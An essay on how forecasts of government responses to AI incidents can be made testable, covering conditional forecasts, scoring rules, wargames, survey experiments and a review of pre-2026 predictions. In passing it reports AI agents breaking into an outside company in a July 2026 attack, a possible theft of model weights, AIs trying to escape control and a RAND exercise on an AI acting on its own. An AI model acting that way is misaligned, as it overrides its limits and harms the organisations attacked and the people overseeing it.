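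The forecasters' explanations are as useful as their numbers. Forecasters drew opposite conclusions about governments from Anthropic's earlier decision to voluntarily hold back a model called Mythos. Those who expected an early government restriction took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected a late one argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves.

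### If there is an incident

The claim that a warning shot would lead to restriction is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected such forecasts at a two-day workshop. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that participants gave a 30% chance of American limits on computing power for training by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% otherwise. Participants repeatedly explained the difference by saying that a warning shot would win support for policies that politicians would not yet consider. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Aldred advises against treating the results as authoritative.

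The workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The participants gave this an 80% chance of happening by 2030. The definition does not say how bad a disaster must be, so a minor accident could qualify if a foreign minister expressed concern about it. A serious near miss might not count if nobody called it a disaster.

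A forecaster can score an ordinary prediction with the Brier score,

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a moderate catastrophe had occurred in time and no limits had followed, the 30% forecast would have scored 0.09. If no catastrophe occurred, the 30% forecast gets no score at all, and only the 10% forecast can be marked. Somebody who gives a 90% chance that a catastrophe would bring a treaty therefore risks nothing for as long as there is no catastrophe.

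Metaculus asked when AI systems would be able to develop AI software, both if the United States restricted computing power before 2026 and if it did not. The 12 forecasters predicted July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without them, which implies that restrictions would delay the technology by 15 months. The United States imposed no restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. Events can still show whether the second forecast was right, but they cannot test the predicted 15-month delay, which is what a policymaker would want to know.

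Even a conditional forecast that someone can score doesn't show that the incident caused the response. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. With fast progress there is an 80% chance of an incident and a 35% chance of restrictions. With slow progress the chances are 20% and 5%. Suppose also that at either speed the incident makes no difference to whether governments act. Then

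P(restrictions, given an incident) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 29%

P(restrictions, given no incident) = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 11%.

These are almost the workshop's figures, even though the incident had no effect. It was only a sign of fast progress, which led to restrictions for other reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress. Asking about a response with and without an incident at each speed would help separate the incident's effect from that of fast progress, though other factors, such as a change of government, could still influence both the incident and the response.

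### How much one incident can settle

Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that a severe incident would bring a binding international agreement, and another gives 10%. If an incident occurs and no agreement follows, the second forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the first 0.5. The evidence favours the second by

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 to 1.

Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally credible should now put only about 64% on the second. Five independent incidents without an agreement would favour the second by 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1. A single agreement would favour the first by 0.5 / 0.1, or 5 to 1. If the agreement came after four incidents without one, the evidence would still favour the second by about 2 to 1.

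Collecting five severe incidents could take a very long time. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely to come by 2035 as later. Together, these medians imply a roughly 31% chance by 2035. The incidents would also not be fully independent.

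Vague wording weakens the evidence further. If there is a 20% chance that a judge counts a joint statement or a new hotline as an agreement when no real agreement follows, the first forecaster's chance of a yes rises from 50% to 60%, and the second's from 10% to 28%. A yes then favours the first forecaster by only about 2 to 1 (0.6 / 0.28), instead of 5 to 1. A no still favours the second by 1.8 to 1, because in this example the judge never misses a real agreement.

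In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions about AI risk whose answers would change people's minds more. They interviewed 24 people and wrote 75 questions, then asked eight superforecasters how each answer would alter their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They scored each question for value of information, which is high when an answer would change a forecaster's mind a lot and is reasonably likely. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. On average, it scored 6.3% of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. A popular question about limits on computing power scored 0.13%.

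Several of the 75 questions describe warning shots with exact thresholds. One would resolve as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did any of several things, such as freezing assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Judges should find these thresholds easy to apply, but because they are so exact, an alarming event of an unexpected kind may not count. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, falls far short of both.

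The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, groups similar to those used in *Conditional Trees*, and looked for events that would narrow their disagreement. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a typical pair, one from each group, differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Learning the answer to one of the best questions due to be settled by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030, so a government's response to an incident this decade would leave most of it unresolved.

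### Forecasting decades ahead

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found surprisingly little evidence on forecasts that span ten years or more. Most old forecasts were too vague to score, few included probabilities, and it was hard to tell which had been difficult to make. He concluded that the record was not good enough to show how well people make such forecasts, but he did not conclude that making them is impossible.

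In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage. The researchers had chosen things that rarely change to give the forecasters a fair chance. The response to an AI incident is harder to forecast because the technology changes every few months and there is no settled body of experience in which to specialise.

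A good score on the early part of a long forecast can be misleading. When the treaty question about the United States and China reached its first deadline, at the start of 2025, Metaculus awarded the community 98.2 points. The site's formula gives

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability that forecasters gave to what actually happened. The maximum is 100, and a guess of 50% earns nothing. A score of 98.2 corresponds to a steady 98.8% on "no treaty". Nobody had expected a treaty within months, so this success says almost nothing about the same forecasters' 19% for 2030.

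### Tabletop exercises

RAND, an American research institute, has run an exercise called Robot Insurgency about losing control of AI. The players act as senior American security officials who meet after a wave of damaging cyberattacks. At first they do not know whether a foreign government, some other group or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. Most of what they can sensibly do depends on the answer, because they might retaliate against a foreign government if it were responsible but work with it if it were not. RAND drew lessons mainly about preparation, such as the need to analyse an attack quickly and to arrange contacts with AI companies and other governments beforehand.

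The game Intelligence Rising covers years instead of days. Teams play governments and AI companies. They invest in research, negotiate and spy on one another while facilitators introduce events. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe what facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game dramatically.

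The share of games that ended in agreement does not give a real-world probability of agreement. The same small group wrote the rules and ran the sessions, so the 43 games are not independent pieces of evidence. If the rules reward cooperation, players who are trying to win will discover that. The account also rests on facilitators' experience, which may favour the memorable games, and the players had no voters or shareholders to answer to.

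Role-play can predict some decisions better than expert judgment. Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) tested how well people could predict the decisions made in six real conflicts. Game theorists picked the actual decision from a short list 37% of the time, and students who only read descriptions of the conflicts did so 28% of the time. When groups acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. An AI crisis would probably involve more parties and less clearly defined choices than these conflicts did.

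Organisers could make these games more informative by randomly choosing which ones include a particular event. Suppose they ran 40 games and introduced a warning shot in a random half, and agreements followed in 12 of the 20 games with the warning and 6 of the 20 without. The gap is large, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 11% of the time. Even stronger statistical evidence would show only that the warning affected people playing this game under these rules.

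Exercises are better at revealing what nobody has thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design war games during the Cold War, remarked that no one can list the things that would never occur to them. If the players in Robot Insurgency discover that no agency has the authority to disconnect a data centre, that finding is useful even if the scenario is unrealistic, because officials can check it against the law.

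### Survey experiments

Ordinary polls lack a comparison group, and their questions can also be hard to interpret. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would give the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. This is stronger evidence of commitment than a poll answer, but the measures don't address the AI models run in those data centres.

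Experiments solve the comparison problem by assigning people to groups at random. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harm or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern throughout. But the headlines were about risk rather than an incident, and greater worry about a danger doesn't show that people would support a particular law.

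A closer test would give one group an account of an AI agent breaking into a company, a second group the same account with human hackers as the culprits, and a third an unrelated story. All three would then say whether they supported a limit on training larger models. The second group matters because a frightening story about computers might raise support for regulation whoever was to blame. If about half of people support the limit anyway, detecting a rise of 5 percentage points with 80% reliability takes about 1,570 people in each group:

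(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

If half the effect faded within a month, detecting the rest would take four times as many people. The July 2026 attack has also made the experiment harder to run, because many people in the comparison groups have already heard of a real incident. The difference between groups may therefore understate the effect of first hearing about one.

The bigger doubt is whether the change lasts. Druckman and Nelson (2003) changed people's opinions on campaign finance with newspaper articles and found no trace of the effect ten days later. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had people read opinion articles, and about half of the initial effect lasted at least a month. The pattern is similar after real events. Gallup found that 60% of Americans wanted stricter gun laws in October 2017, 67% in March 2018, shortly after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida,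 and 61% in October 2018.

Temporary support can still matter if legislators have a bill ready to pass. But participants in an experiment consider a policy in isolation, while voters also hear from its opponents. A more demanding experiment would tell participants that the limit could let China take the lead in AI or make their favourite AI service more expensive, and would ask them again a month later. Support that lasted despite the counterarguments and the delay would be stronger evidence that the policy could withstand lobbying.

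### Scoring the predictions made before July 2026

The incidents of 2026 give forecasters a first chance to compare their expectations with what happened. One example is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), which concerned pauses before 2026, for safety reasons, in training runs "above a certain size". The forecast probability was 2.5% near the end. Under Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a pause of any length counted. The table compares this and other predictions with the record up to 4 December 2026.

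| Prediction | Source | Chance given | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company pauses all large training runs before 2026 | Metaculus, late 2025 | 2.5% | OpenAI's first known pause came about seven months after the deadline |
| The US requires reports of large training runs by 2026 | Aldred, 2023 | 15% | Happened in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| The US limits computing power for training by 2027 | Aldred, 2023 | 15% | Not so far |
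| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | Aldred, 2023 | 50% | Disputable, probably not so far |
| New federal AI safety requirement in 2026 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 23% | Not so far |
| The US, UK or EU restricts a model's first release by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 50% | Open |

The pause forecast shows how much can depend on a deadline. People who gave 2.5% were right about 2025, but anyone who took the figure to mean that companies would never stop training for safety reasons was wrong within a year. OpenAI's pauses might not have qualified even if they had come before the deadline. The first covered some kinds of training and its largest planned run, and it is debatable whether that counts as "all" runs above some size.

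The second row shows the clearest surprise. Workshop participants thought the American government was unlikely to make companies report large training runs, but President Biden ordered them to do so five months after Aldred published the results, even though no disaster had prompted him. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A forecaster who gave the reporting rule a 15% chance gets a poor Brier score of 0.72, although one who predicted that no such rule would last would have been right.

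Tam, in *United States*, wrote in late November that the bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports and shutdown powers had not yet become federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading House sponsor still rewriting her bill. The question of whether a new federal requirement will come this year stays open until the end of December, but the forecasters who doubted it look likely to be right.

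Optimists and pessimists can both claim success on the proposed joint commitment because of how the question is worded. It requires a joint statement from three companies. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed slower development, and both companies slowed some of their own work, but they did so separately. Neither the July letter nor the White House accord committed any company to slow down. The pessimists therefore have the better case, though the optimists were closer to right about how the companies would behave.

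Other questions leave even more room for interpretation. A Manifold market resolves to yes if campaigners bring about a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027. Two of three conditions must hold. One is that three of the five leading companies carry out "significant voluntary slowdowns", and another is that three leading countries have "substantial regulatory barriers". OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed down for weeks at a time. If a third company did the same, traders would have to decide whether a six-week slowdown is significant, because the rules set no minimum length.

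Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 was also open to interpretation. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would hold regular talks on superintelligence. In November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded the agreement. These events fit both a prediction of "more international cooperation after a scare" and a prediction of no binding limits. Metaculus's June forecast, a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier development, is much easier to judge, and neither event would count as such an agreement.

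Essays are harder to score than forecasts. lc predicted that an accident killing huge numbers of people would lead to a near shutdown, so a break-in that hurt nobody does not test the prediction. Soares expected warning shots to change little, and the lack of any binding limit fits his view. But it fits lc's nearly as well, since lc never claimed that harmless incidents would be enough, so it does little to favour either view. Bensinger's statement that a warning shot might delay AI or hasten it was sensible, but hardly any outcome could have shown it to be wrong.

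In August 2025, If Anyone Builds It expected little from future warnings. It said that a minimal, unserious or counterproductive reaction would not be surprising, but also that a minor disaster might turn the public against AI. Together these statements cover most possible outcomes. It also made a bolder prediction, that when AIs "try a little harder to escape tomorrow, it won't be news". The July attack was in the news for months, which counts against this prediction, though a defender could reply that more than a thousand agents breaking into another company went well beyond trying "a little harder".

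Even a precise question can test something other than what readers assume. The Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm* gives a 7% chance of confirmation that OpenAI's agents took any of the company's model weights. If it resolves "no", that would mean nobody had confirmed a theft by the deadline, not that no theft had occurred.

### Predictions that change what happens

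Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about governments and campaigners can change what it predicts, because they read it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate change. Warnings of severe harm have led to regulation and investment in clean energy, which have made the worst outcomes less likely. If scientists allowed for that reaction in their forecasts, they might weaken the worry that causes it.

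The same can happen with predictions of the response. Suppose that campaigners work harder when forecasters say that a response is unlikely, and that the true chance of a response is

*R* = 0.5 − 0.4*f*,

where *f* is the published forecast. If forecasters publish 10%, the chance rises to 46%. If they publish 50%, campaigners relax and it falls to 30%. Only a forecast of about 36% comes true. Pessimism could equally make campaigners give up, in which case a low forecast would help to bring about the inaction it predicts. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for AI, and they may well differ between a volunteer deciding whether to join a campaign and a legislator deciding whether to draft a bill.

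*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts to avoid this problem. A forecaster can estimate the probability of a response both with and without a bill ready when the incident occurs. Campaigners who read both estimates learn that preparation may help, and acting on this does not make either forecast wrong. Forecasters could also keep their predictions from influencing the response by lodging them with a third party and publishing them only after the event, but then nobody could use them to prepare.

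Forecasts are hardest to test when they have legal force. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an agency give AI forecasting models access to every leading company's code and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster over the next 1 to 12 months if the company's plans went ahead, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. If regulators then stopped the plans, nobody could find out whether the estimate had been right. The agency could score only the forecasts low enough to let companies continue, so false alarms would be much harder to detect than missed dangers.

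### A template for a testable claim

"A warning shot would make governments act" cannot fail, because some government will always do something. A claim that could fail needs an event, an actor, a measure, a deadline and a comparison:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Before 2030, an AI system used in a cyberattack, or outside its developer's control, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and an official inquiry names it as a material cause within six months |
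| Actor | The United States and China, both |
| Measure | They sign a written agreement that limits the training of more capable models. Talks, hotlines and joint statements do not count |
| Deadline | Two years after the incident |
| Comparison | The chance of the same agreement over two years with no such incident and the same pace of AI progress |

The harm threshold in the example comes from a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of harm on that scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey set its financial threshold a hundred times higher, so many incidents would count under one definition but not the other. A forecaster can use either definition, as long as they choose it before the incident and say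 who will judge whether it was met.

When people forecast the response to an incident, they most often leave out how likely the same response would be without it. One forecaster might give a 15% chance with the incident and 5% without it, which means they think the incident would triple the chance. Another might give 15% in both cases because they think warning shots make no difference. If they stated only the first number, they would appear to agree.

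An event this severe may not happen before 2030, in which case the main claim would go unscored. Forecasters can guard against this by also making forecasts about smaller events, using the same five parts. For instance, they could give the chance that Congress passes a binding limit on training within a year of an AI agent's next confirmed break-in at an outside organisation, and the chance that it does so in a year without one. At least six such break-ins came to light between July and September 2026, so forecasters would probably not have to wait long to score the first forecast.
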